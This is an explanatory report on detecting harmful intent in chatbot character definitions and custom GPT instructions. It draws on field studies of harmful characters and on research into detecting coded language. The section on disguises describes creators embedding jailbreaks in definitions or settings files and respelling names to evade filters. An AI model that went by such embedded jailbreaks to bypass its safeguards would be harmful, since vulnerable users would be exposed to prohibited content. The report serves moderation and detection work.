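# Detecting harmful intent in benign-seeming character definitions and system prompts

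## Character definitions, system prompts and the kinds of harm that words can hide

A character definition is a text that describes the character an AI model should play, including its personality, history, setting and manner of speech. It is usually part of a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, given before a conversation starts, for how the model should behave throughout it. The role the model plays as a result is its persona. People write a great many character definitions. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) collected about three million characters from a single character platform, a service where users create and publish characters and chat with those made by others.

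Many of these characters exist for play. A minority steer the model toward behaviour that the platform prohibits, such as sexual role-play with child characters or encouragement to starve, and some of the texts that do this contain no forbidden words. Trust-and-safety teams, who write and enforce a platform's content rules, faced the same problem earlier on social networks. Users there hide meaning in coded language (words that have a special meaning for insiders but look harmless to everyone else), and the same post can be a joke in one place and a threat in another. Whether those teams' methods also work on characters depends first on what a definition contains and what a model does with it.

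### What a definition contains

The fields differ between services. SillyTavern is a program that connects characters to whatever model the user chooses. *Character Design*, part of its manual, lists a name, a description, a short personality summary, a scenario, a first message and sample dialogue. The description can be 200 tokens long or 2,000 (a token is a word or part of one), in any style, and can cover the character's world as well as the character.

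The creation form in JanitorAI's *The Basics* also includes material for visitors: a picture, a public biography and up to ten tags for search and filtering. The biography is never sent to the model, so a character with a friendly biography can have a very different text in the personality field, which the model does use. A reviewer who looks only at the public page has not seen the text that drives the replies. The biography is still worth reading because it may show who the creator made the character for.

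Character.AI has four text fields: a short description that works as a subtitle, a greeting, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a free-form definition of up to 32,000. In Lee and Joseph's sample, only 33 percent of characters had a long description and only 4 percent had a definition. The second figure may be too low, because Lee and Joseph collected only what visitors can see, and Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) point out in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that most characters do not show their full definitions. Even so, many characters probably consist of just a name, a subtitle and an opening line, which gives a detector little text to analyse. The model may not need more if the name is famous, because it already learned the character's personality in training. By Lee and Joseph's conservative count, about a quarter of the English-language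 characters they analysed came from an existing fictional world or fan community.

Some creators also attach a collection of background notes, called a lorebook. *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 investigation by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, describes a lorebook as a set of keywords with added context. The program inserts a note only when its conditions are met, so the prompt at the start of a conversation may not contain all the notes the model will later read.

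### How the parts become one prompt

When a user of a character platform types a line, the software sends the model much more than that line. SillyTavern's *Prompts* describes a prompt that starts with a main instruction, by default a single sentence asking the model to write the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user. The prompt also includes the character definition, any background notes, a description of the user's own role, sample dialogue and the conversation so far, and it usually ends with final instructions. SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager* explains how users can reorder these pieces or switch them off. Character.AI builds billions of prompts a day from similar ingredients, including pinned memories and the whole chat history, according to Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese version of a company post on prompt design.

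The definition shapes every reply because the model retains nothing between replies, so the software resends the definition and the conversation each time the user writes. SillyTavern, for example, includes the name, description, personality and scenario in every request. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, the software drops the oldest messages but keeps the definition. On an early model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token definition filled about half the space. Current models have far more room.

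According to SillyTavern's manual, changing the main instruction has little effect once a chat is under way, because the model uses earlier messages as a guide to events and style. The first message therefore has more influence than its length suggests. The software sends it once, at the start of the history, and later replies tend to imitate it. Final instructions can matter even more, because the model usually gives them priority over the main instruction, and a character can come with its own. A reviewer who reads only the description field may miss a sentence elsewhere that overrides it. The assembled prompt is the thing to examine, though it can vary between runs because SillyTavern has a placeholder that picks a random item from a list.

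Whoever writes a definition does not fully control how the model behaves. The company that develops a model trains it to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's own rules as well as instructions from developers and users. The same definition may therefore lead one model to refuse and another to comply fully.

Custom GPTs work in much the same way. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured with instructions, files and tools and can share with others. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the instructions apply to every conversation, while users see the name, description and suggested opening questions. Outsiders cannot inspect the instructions or files, so they have to judge a custom GPT by its answers, as Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards Safer Chatbots*.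 OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard date, with later dates for some workspaces. Plugins, which will replace them, also combine reusable instructions with reference files and connected apps, so the problem of reviewing instructions will remain.

### Where the harm can lie

Harm can sit in the surface text, in a coded meaning, or in the circumstances around the text.

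Harm can appear in the surface text, where the words state the prohibited content openly. This is fairly common, and Graphika found creators who put a character's harmful theme directly in its name, description or tags. A moderation classifier, which is a model that labels whether a text breaks a rule, can use these words as evidence, although creators also respell words to get past filters.

Readers can understand a coded definition only if they already know the code. Graphika's analysts found terms borrowed from fan communities and a celebrity's name that stands in for a forbidden topic. Such a definition looks ordinary to most readers, but it is about as plain as an open label to those who know the code. A detector with an accurate, up-to-date vocabulary of these terms can in principle identify the meaning from the text alone.

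Harm can also come from the circumstances in which words are used. The words then have only their ordinary meaning, so a dictionary of coded terms doesn't help. The harm depends on who wrote them, who receives them and what those people do next. Graphika traced characters through networks of accounts that promote eating disorders, where members swap advice on building and using the characters. A link posted there reaches a different audience from the same link on a sports forum.

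One character can involve all of these kinds of harm, and many probably do. Distinguishing them matters because each calls for different evidence: the words in the definition, knowledge of a group's language, or data from outside the definition.

### Three meanings of "harmful intent"

The phrase "harmful intent" conflates what the author wants, what the text makes the model do, and what users do with the result, though these often differ. An author may write a cruel villain for a horror story with no wish to hurt anyone. Wei and colleagues, who studied unsafe answers on character platforms, acknowledge that a fictional world with only inoffensive characters would lack depth. An author with bad aims may write a definition that the model mostly refuses to follow. Users may also use an innocent character in harmful ways that its author never imagined.

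A detector can only infer what the author wants from traces such as the wording, the author's other characters, and the places where the author advertises them. These traces are often ambiguous. For example, some creators mark disturbing content with a warning tag from fan fiction. Graphika interprets the tag as an attempt to protect other users, but anyone looking for that content can also search for the tag.

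The text's effect on the model is much easier to determine. Reviewers can predict it by reading the definition and its surroundings without running it (static review), or observe it by talking to the resulting persona and examining its answers (behavioural testing). Observations still need careful interpretation, because a prohibited answer may come from the author's instructions, an uploaded file, or the underlying model, which might have answered the same way with no instructions at all. Rodriguez and colleagues call this attribution uncertainty. The obvious control is to ask the model the same question without the definition and compare the answers.

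Few people can see the conversations that show how a character definition or system prompt is used. The builder of a custom GPT cannot read its users' chats, according to OpenAI, and outside researchers have no access either. Some users publish transcripts to demonstrate something or to boast, but they choose which chats to show. A company that stores the conversations can see that a user is describing meals of a few hundred calories, though it may still not know whether the user is ill, researching a novel or testing the system.

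### Two identical coaches

An invented example, a strict nutrition coach, illustrates these distinctions. The definition describes the coach as curt and impatient with excuses. The coach expects a daily record of food and weight, holds the user to a target weight by a fixed date, and praises discipline. In the first message, the coach asks for the day's figures. The definition appears to break no rule and contains no coded terms.

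Two accounts publish this character with identical text in every field, including the name, biography and tags. One account belongs to someone who trains lightweight rowers, who have to meet a weight limit on race day. The other account's owner shares the link among people with eating disorders, who use the coach to push themselves to eat less. Graphika found real "coaches" of this second kind, which members of such communities value for being harsh. The harmful purpose of the ones it describes is visible in their names or in an insulting first message, so the invented pair is a harder case.

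A detector that reads only the definition must give both coaches the same label. If the rule concerns purpose or use, one of those labels will be wrong, and neither more computing power nor a better language model will help. If a share *q* of the copies of a text are harmful, a detector that reads only the text will have an error rate of at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. For the two coaches, that minimum is one half. If one copy in a hundred were harmful, the detector would make the fewest errors by approving them all, which would make it 99 percent accurate while missing every harmful copy.

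Behavioural testing does not separate the pair either, because the same definition on the same model produces the same range of answers to the same questions. A tester who poses as a user with an eating disorder may well find that the coach responds dangerously, but the rowers' copy will then fail the test too. A platform might reasonably require both authors to add a safeguard, but the result does not show why either of them published the character. Telling the two apart requires evidence from the accounts, the audience and the conversations, which are the only things that differ.

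### Counting a detector's mistakes

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when harmful items are rare, as the 99 percent figure suggests. Researchers mostly report other measures, all calculated from the same four counts. For example, a detector might examine 1,000 characters, of which 100 actually break a rule.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
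| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 80 of 120, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4 percent. The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule, which is 10 percent in this table. With a lower base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would give lower precision.

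All of these figures depend on how someone decided which items belong in the "breaks the rule" row, and studies decide that in different ways. Wei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for a model that picks out less safe characters, as measured by the characters' answers to a set of test questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report 0.975 for an automated judge of policy violations, whose verdicts they compared with human ones. The two scores can't be compared directly because the systems do different jobs, and neither score shows whether a detector could tell the rowers' coach from its twin.

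## Harmful characters and custom chatbots found on public platforms

The base rate of harmful characters is hard to measure because counting them requires detecting them first. Two field studies give the best figures so far. Graphika searched five character platforms in January 2025 for three categories of harm. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) followed the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs, for eight months in 2024 and looked for GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules. Both studies started from text that creators had displayed publicly, so they mostly counted harm that creators had made little effort to hide.

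### What keyword searches found on character platforms

Graphika chose Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for their traffic. Its analysts entered search terms for each category on each site and recorded characters that were active on January 31, 2025.

Analysts found more than 10,000 characters labelled as sexualised minors or as role-playing with them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, a site for sharing character definitions, which had 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 more labelled as underage and available for abusive role-play. The analysts report "over 100 instances" for the other four platforms. They counted characters by their labels and did not chat with any of them.

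The gap between Chub AI and the rest may reflect different rules and audiences, but the search method could also have produced part of it. Graphika notes that some users browse characters through outside catalogues because a platform may block searches for certain words. An analyst searching inside such a platform will also get fewer results, so a low count does not necessarily mean that the site has few such characters.

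Graphika gives no total for eating disorder characters. Besides the harsh "coaches", it found companion characters that praise a user's fasting and claim to be fasting too. Individual characters of these kinds had drawn between 3,000 and 15,000 chats.

Violent extremists and hateful stereotypes were much rarer. Graphika found no more than 50 on any platform, among what it describes as tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. The true share may be far smaller, since *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 million characters on Character.AI alone. But Graphika's analysts searched for only a sample of extremist keywords, so they probably missed some.

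Graphika also studied the people who build these characters. It collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement over six months from each of eight Reddit forums and grouped them by meaning. It also used data on who follows whom to map accounts on X that share an interest in eating disorders or self-harm, and its analysts read 4chan archives and public Discord servers. The eating-disorder networks and the fan communities around real murderers existed before the technology and adopted characters as a new tool. Communities for unrestricted erotic role-play formed around the technology, and they run competitions, take commissions and poll members on what to build next. Extremist characters with no erotic purpose seemed to come from individuals working alone.

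When a character comes from a community, investigators can trace it through the links, discussions and shared instructions that members leave, but when a creator works alone, a detector may have only the definition to examine.

### From 755,297 custom GPTs to 2,051

The GPT Store's front page shows only about 200 GPTs. To reach the others, Shen and colleagues wrote a program that entered the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box every two weeks, starting on March 26, 2024. After 16 rounds it had collected 755,297 GPTs.

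OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini then did the first screening. It read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of eleven prohibited uses, such as fraud or malware. The researchers ran this three times and averaged the scores. To choose a cut-off, two researchers hand-labelled 459 GPTs with scores of 0.5 or more. A cut-off of 0.70 gave the best F1 score, 0.78, with 74 percent precision and 83 percent recall.

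This left 3,166 GPTs. Two researchers read all of them and kept the 2,051 that both considered misused. These came from 1,634 builders and made up about one in 370 of all the GPTs collected.

Simpler screening methods did not work. One measured how similar in meaning a GPT's text was to a description of each prohibited use. At its best setting, it had 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision on a test set in which about half the items were misused, so it did no better than flagging everything. Shen and colleagues point out that a tool for detecting fake news and a tool for writing it have very similar descriptions.

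The 2,051 GPTs differ considerably from the characters Graphika found. The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338), which includes gambling tips. One builder published 97 GPTs in four hours, all meant to help AI-written text evade detectors. The researchers found no GPTs in the category for child sexual abuse material. Adding the two studies' totals or comparing them as rates would make little sense.

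It is unclear how many misused GPTs the screening missed. The recall of 83 percent applies only to GPTs that the model had already scored at 0.5 or higher, because the test set contained no others. The researchers also read 120 random GPTs that the system had passed and found none misused, but that result is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of up to 2.5 percent. Among 750,000 GPTs, that would be more than 18,000, about nine times the number found. The real figure could be far lower, but a sample of 120 is too small to show it. The reviewers also read the same public fields as the model, so both would have missed a well-disguised GPT.

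Requiring both reviewers to agree makes the count even more conservative. Shen and colleagues examined 120 of the cases on which the reviewers had disagreed. Of these, 40 GPTs advertised a harmless purpose but lent themselves to misuse, 38 had alarming names but innocent opening questions, and 37 were named after real or fictional criminals. The final count excludes all 40 GPTs in the first group, which are the closest match in the data to a benign-seeming definition.

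A current model would probably score the same text more accurately than GPT-4o mini did in 2024, but it would still be limited to the name, the description and the opening questions.

### Removals and returns

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73 percent) were gone, and more disappeared in the following weeks. Creators also delete or hide their own work, so a disappearance does not prove enforcement. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) found that 5,462 apps disappeared from six stores over five months, and they attributed only 132 of the removals to likely policy violations. But the spike in disappearances after Shen and colleagues' report came directly after it and was the largest in the eight months of data, so OpenAI very likely acted on the list.

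Many of these GPTs had been public for months, although OpenAI says it uses both automated and human review. An outside team could identify them from their names, descriptions or opening questions alone. So the review process had let through at least some GPTs that stated their purpose openly rather than disguising it.

Five builders published another misused GPT after OpenAI had removed an earlier one. One of them reused the old title, removing only the word that had revealed the GPT's purpose. The researchers found these cases because the builders kept their accounts and the new GPTs still looked suspicious. Their method would miss returning builders who opened a new account or rewrote the whole description, so five is a minimum and is little evidence of how often removal deters builders.

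### Evidence from outside the description

Shen and colleagues also checked web links, because a careful builder could keep all three public fields clean. Builders can attach a website to their profile after proving they control it. The researchers extracted 26,275 domains from the data on all the GPTs, followed any redirects, and checked the results with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors. They treated a domain as malicious if at least four vendors flagged it.

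The scan identified 50 malicious domains, which appeared on 446 GPTs by 50 builders. Vendors had labelled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and 2 as spam, with some overlap. Builders presented most of the GPTs as legitimate services, such as new trading platforms. Three builders linked to a domain that VirusTotal rated clean but that redirected visitors to a malicious one.

This method is useful because it doesn't depend on wording. The scan gives good evidence about a builder but much weaker evidence about the instructions the builder wrote. For example, one builder had 80 GPTs with ordinary titles, for tasks such as coding and logo design, and a suspected malware site appeared next to the builder's name. GPTs connected to that site had drawn 139,435 interactions. These GPTs may have done exactly what their titles promised and served only to bring people to the link. The scan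 also has nothing to check when a character simply keeps the user talking.

Comparing an app's public description with its hidden instructions would be a more direct test. To try this, Hou and colleagues collected 786,036 apps from six stores, including the GPT Store and Character.AI, and obtained the instructions of 57,317, or 7 percent. Some stores let creators publish their instructions, but the researchers had to extract those of GPT Store apps by reverse engineering. They report 15,146 apps with misleading descriptions. If all of these were among the apps with readable instructions, more than a quarter of that group had misleading descriptions.

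A mismatch does not prove bad intent, since one careless line of description also produces a mismatch, and Hou and colleagues classify these apps as having only "abusive potential". Even so, the result suggests that the public description, which was almost all Shen and colleagues had to read, is often a poor guide to the instructions the model receives.

### How creators disguise a character

The disguises in these studies fall into a few kinds, which differ in where evidence of harmful intent remains and therefore in what input a detector needs.

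A definition with indirect wording implies a detail that a rule depends on, such as a character's age, without stating it. As with coded language, a reader who can recognise the meaning will still find it in the text.

Altered spelling is a cruder disguise. Graphika judged that creators had almost certainly respelled some characters' names to avoid filters, and found that they relied on the picture to show who was meant. Strangers browsing the platform must still be able to recognise the character, so a detector has access to the same cues. This doesn't hold if the creator shares the link privately and explains the character when sharing it.

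Text and image can also contradict each other. Some definitions state that a character is an adult, while the picture and the character's replies present a child. For a reviewer who reads only the text, this false statement is worse than having no information, because the character will appear to satisfy a rule about age. Catching this requires comparing the fields, which Shen and colleagues' screening did not do because their model read only text.

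A harmful chatbot is hardest to detect when its description is harmless and its purpose is evident only elsewhere, such as in hidden instructions, an uploaded file, an outside service or a linked website. Graphika found that creators often embed jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, in character definitions or in separate settings files that users share. When the jailbreak is in a settings file, even a reviewer who can read the full definition will not see it. Shen and colleagues extracted the instructions of one misused GPT and found a well-known jailbreak in them. They had noticed that GPT only because one of its suggested opening questions was a request for help with something illegal.

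### Which cases the two studies could not see

Outsiders cannot read a custom GPT's instructions, so Shen and colleagues would have had to question each GPT to find a hidden purpose. OpenAI limited each of their four paid accounts to 40 prompts every three hours, and they estimated that asking every GPT one question would take four to six years. They therefore tested only GPTs they had already identified as misused, and they state that the study does not cover GPTs whose descriptions reveal nothing and that link to no website.

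Graphika's analysts could often read more of a character's definition, but only after finding the character through a search term. Their network maps helped somewhat, because community members post links to characters that a keyword search might miss. The analysts still could not access private characters or closed groups.

Both studies therefore undercount well-disguised cases by an unknown amount. Their samples could also mislead anyone who uses them to build or test a detector. The 2,051 GPTs entered the dataset because their public text revealed that they were harmful, so a moderation classifier's good performance on them shows only that it can recognise GPTs of that kind.

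### Newer counts from 2026

Later, larger studies measure different things. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 Character.AI characters between April and August 2025 and analysed 2,468 of them: 1,468 very popular ones and 1,000 drawn at random from those in English. The random sample avoids the bias of search terms but is too small to measure rare harms. If prohibited characters were as rare as misused GPTs, it would contain about three.

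The sample does show that dark themes are common in ordinary role-play. Violence appeared in 12 percent of the random characters and 22 percent of the popular ones, and unequal power in 16 and 26 percent. The researchers compare the power imbalance to a familiar device in romantic fiction, and most of these characters probably break no rule. A detector that reacted to violence alone would flag about one in eight of the random characters.

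Kieserman and colleagues also confirmed that Character.AI used a basic keyword filter when people created characters. They nevertheless came across one character whose description called it a paedophile, and it was still online several months after they reported it. This is a single case, but the description disguised nothing. Futurism reported in March 2026 that CNN had found several characters modelled on school shooters on the same platform, a year after Graphika had described such characters there.

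The newest violation rate for custom GPTs looks much higher. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026 and scored 1,500 of them against OpenAI's policies, again from public text. They classified 49.8 percent as violating the policies, compared with about 0.3 percent in the earlier study.

This does not mean that misuse has risen sharply. Ogundoyin and colleagues examined only medical GPTs, while Shen and colleagues excluded health advice because OpenAI's rule on it had become unclear. The result also depends on the cut-off, which Ogundoyin and colleagues set at 0.45 using a clustering algorithm. The algorithm groups scores by how close together they are, so it would draw a dividing line even if every GPT complied. Their figure is more useful for comparisons within the sample. Among the most-used GPTs, 54 percent exceeded the cut-off,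 compared with 34 percent of the least-used, so popularity was evidently no sign of compliance.

This evidence doesn't show whether harmful characters have become more or less common since 2024. Openly labelled ones were still easy to find in 2026, but no one has yet counted the disguised ones. The original studies are also becoming harder to repeat. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create custom GPTs, and according to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on October 26, 2026.

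## Working out what coded words mean

The two field studies searched or screened public text, so they could detect a coded term only if an analyst or a model already knew it. Moderators on social networks face the same problem. Researchers have tried to help them, first with lists of known terms and more recently with language models that explain unfamiliar ones. Almost all of their experiments use posts or reviews, so the value of these methods for character definitions can only be inferred.

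### Term lists and why they decay

The simplest detector compares the words in a text with a list of forbidden terms and flags any match. This is fast and needs little computing power, and a moderator can see at once what caused the flag. But Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that many code words are also everyday words. A list that includes them therefore flags innocent posts. Users who notice a ban can also invent another term.

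Lists of coded words take a lot of work to compile. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 dog whistles, with more than 1,000 variants. A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for the public and a second, often hateful, meaning for a narrower group. The glossary draws on academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. These sources usually record a term only after an outsider has noticed it.

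By then the term may be losing its coded use. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, a television advertisement for George Bush used the case of Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison, to appeal to racial fears without mentioning race. Critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced the name through speeches in Congress and found that very conservative members used it in 1988, but that use soon shifted toward more liberal members. Many of these later speakers were presumably criticising the tactic, but a list that still treated the name as a dog whistle would have flagged them.

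Other codes stay too rare to enter a list. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) examines Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, where some customers hide complaints behind puns. In the title's pun, the Chinese for "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" said quickly. Of the 184 different coded expressions found, 111 appeared only once, while the most common appeared 102 times. A list made from one batch of reviews would catch the common expressions in the next batch but miss many of the rare ones.

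Moderation classifiers that learn from labelled examples can also miss coded words. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap in each with a slur, a dog whistle or an ordinary name for a group. They submitted the resulting 7,665 sentences to Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. Sentences with dog whistles received much lower scores on average, although they used the same hateful templates.

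Word lists are still useful as a first step because they quickly narrow millions of texts to those that contain a suspicious word. A second step is then needed to work out what the word means in each text.

### Finding new code words from the company they keep

A code word tends to appear in the same kinds of sentences as the word it replaces. Zhu and colleagues used this to find new code words from only a large collection of posts and the plain names of the forbidden things.

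Suppose a diet forum bans talk of chocolate, and its members start writing "gravel" instead. The program first collects every sentence that contains "chocolate" and blanks out the word:

- I ate a whole bar of ___ last night.
- Dark ___ melts more slowly than milk.
- Why is ___ so hard to find?

The program then gives these sentences to BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. The researchers had trained it further on posts from the forums they were studying. If "chocolate" is among BERT's top five predictions for a blank, the program keeps the sentence. It would probably drop the third sentence, because almost anything can be hard to find.

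Finally, the program goes through the model's vocabulary and adds up the probability of each word across the remaining blanks. In symbols, the score of a candidate word *c* is the sum of *h*(*c*, *m*) over all retained sentences *m*, where *h*(*c*, *m*) is the probability that the model gives to *c* in the blank of *m*. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Candidate | "a whole bar of ___" | "Dark ___ melts" | Score |
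| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gravel | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| candy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| soap | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

"Gravel" comes first because members eat bars of it in the posts the model processed. "Candy" also scores well but is only a related word, so a person still has to check the list. Older methods gave each word a single position on a map of meanings, averaged over all its uses. If most posts about gravel concerned driveways, that position would be close to "sand" and wouldn't reveal the coded use.

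Zhu and colleagues tested the method on online posts about drugs, weapons and sex, and checked the results against published slang lists. Between 40 and 45 percent of the top 20 candidates were on the lists, compared with 5 to 30 percent for the simplest older method. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the candidates counted as wrong in the drug posts were real code words missing from the official list. The researchers could not measure recall, because nobody knew which of the listed terms people had used in a coded sense.

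A second program guessed which forbidden thing a code word stood for. It discarded sentences that seemed to use the word innocently, guessed which name the code word replaced in each of the others, and counted the guesses. For drugs, its first choice was right 20 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for random guessing among the 33 drug names.

Drug slang is a relatively easy case, because each term stands for one thing and people discuss buying and using it in predictable sentences. Zhu and colleagues reported many false matches when they searched for racial slurs. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) confirmed that hateful language is much harder. They gave each system a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and tested whether it could find the rest. The fill-in-the-blank method and a version that handles phrases never scored above about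 2 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall but favours precision.

Their own system, EarShot, looked for posts similar in meaning to those with known dog whistles, then extracted suspicious terms from them. One version used a language model for the extraction. EarShot scored 23 on Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, but only 6 on posts from Gab, a social network where such language is common, and 5 on a sample of seven million tweets. One version found 60 percent of the target terms in the tweets, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions was a known dog whistle. Some of the others may have been real terms that no one had listed, but a moderator would still have had to read them all. The systems also had trouble with emoji and with recently coined terms, which moderators most need help with.

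These language models were small, and current ones would probably do better. The method also needs a lot of text, so a single definition is too short, but a platform with millions of definitions could search them together. The method would work less well for the many characters that have only a name, a subtitle and a greeting.

### Separating coded from ordinary uses

Once a code word is known, a detector still has to decide whether a particular writer is using it as code. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) used language models for this. Each prompt contained a definition of dog whistles, one term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and the model had to pick out the coded uses. The researchers asked the same question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed.

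The researchers tested this method on 124 hand-labelled examples of 13 terms. In the best result, 96.2 percent of the uses that GPT-4 marked as coded were in fact coded. Recall fell as they required more consistent answers, because the method discarded every case where the model's answers varied too much.

Kruk and colleagues then ran a keyword search on Reddit comments and speeches in Congress, which returned about seven million passages. They gave GPT-4 a random 100,000 of these and kept the 16,550 that it consistently marked as coded. When they checked 400 of them by hand, precision was 85.3 percent, well below the result of the small test. It rose to 89.4 percent when they also counted as correct terms used with a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary. Most of the remaining errors were passages in which people referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, for example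 to criticise it.

The task is harder when a model isn't given the term and its meaning. Kruk and colleagues also gave models 100 single examples, half of them with a dog whistle, and asked whether one was present and what it meant. The best model was right about whether a dog whistle was present 86.7 percent of the time, but it gave the right meaning only 73.5 percent of the time. Crowdworkers scored 66.8 and 47.3 percent. They were members of the general public, so this comparison doesn't show that a model outperforms a specialist moderator.

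Coded words could be easier to interpret in a long character definition than in a short post, because the personality, scenario and sample dialogue all narrow down what a word can mean. Fiction makes the author's intent harder to judge, though. A definition may include a villain who uses a dog whistle, and a reviewer can't infer the author's beliefs from that even when the coded meaning is intended.

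### Asking a language model to explain a term

A moderator can also ask a language model what an unknown term means. In 2023, the quality of the answer depended heavily on the wording of the question. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 about 480 forms of the terms in their glossary, using 12 prompts for each, and one of the researchers checked all 5,760 answers. The model gave the covert meaning in 8.5 percent of answers when the prompt neither explained dog whistles nor hinted that the term had a secret meaning, and in 54.3 percent when it did both.

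GPT-3 gave the right meaning for 80.3 percent of the terms in response to at least one of the 12 prompts. It had evidently learned many meanings that it gave only when prompted in certain ways. It did better on the language of mainstream politics (56.0 percent) than on internet slang (29.4 percent). Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised articles that expose dog whistles. If so, the meanings it gives would lag behind the communities' own use, as a term list does.

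Examples of a term in use can make up for some of this. de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist. Specialists in the language of these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum by whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the group. This test identifies in-group language, which may be harmless in content.

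The researchers then had seven language models judge the same words. The best reached an F1 score of 80.0 percent for the misogynist forum and 64.4 percent for the white supremacist one. Part of that gap arose because users of the misogynist forum tended to build new words from a few familiar pieces. Without words containing those pieces, the score for that forum fell to 71.0 percent.

The benefit of context was clearer when the task was to define the terms. When the prompt contained only a term from the misogynist forum and an explanation of in-group language, Llama 3.3 defined 44.7 percent of the terms correctly. With full instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts that used the term, it defined 90.3 percent correctly. With the same help, it correctly defined 73.5 percent of the terms from the white supremacist forum, where many terms are acronyms or symbols whose origin ordinary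 use does not reveal. Example posts can also mislead, as with one term that has a hateful second meaning but was used literally in all ten posts.

A reviewer with a single character definition has no such example posts, but a platform could supply something similar by searching its catalogue for other definitions that contain the word. In the judging task, though, the example posts made most models more likely to label any word as in-group language, so recall rose and precision fell.

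### Recognising a disguise without knowing the word

People who invent code words reuse a limited number of tricks, such as changing the spelling, choosing a word that sounds similar or replacing a word with an emoji. Describing these tricks to a detector may help it recognise terms it has never seen. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tricks into 11 classes and put descriptions of them into the prompts of three recent models. Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky for the test, and 44.8 percent contained coded language.

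The descriptions helped GPT-5.4 most, raising the share of posts it labelled correctly from 78.5 to 84.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 82.2 to 83.2 percent, and DeepSeek V4 from 79.8 to 82.8. Conventional classifiers reached only about 68 percent when tested on code words absent from their training data. Incomplete descriptions could also reduce accuracy, as GPT-5.4 did worse with two older classifications than with none.

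Finding the exact coded expressions was harder. Even with the descriptions, the three models missed between 34 and 41 percent of the expressions. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that their system detects concealment, not harm, since vulnerable people use the same tricks to protect themselves.

The share of coded posts in this test is far higher than in most real collections. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews without preselecting them and found coded language in 19, or 0.35 percent. On their full dataset, in which 12 percent of reviews were coded, the best F1 score was 0.78, with 77 percent precision and 79 percent recall. This implies that the model flagged about 3 percent of the ordinary reviews. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.35 percent, only roughly 8 percent of flagged reviews would be coded. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the ordinary reviews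 in the dataset may have been unusually difficult, but a high score on a test set rich in coded text is still a poor guide to how many false alarms a platform would get.

### What disguise costs the writer

A writer who disguises a message more heavily risks losing readers. Zhu and colleagues expected this to protect their method somewhat, because changing a sentence enough to escape it might make the sentence unintelligible. Wan and colleagues describe a similar tension. They note that a funny or obvious code conceals less once it spreads widely, but few people can read a code obscure enough to hide its meaning well. Even their annotators found some of the expressions in the reviews difficult.

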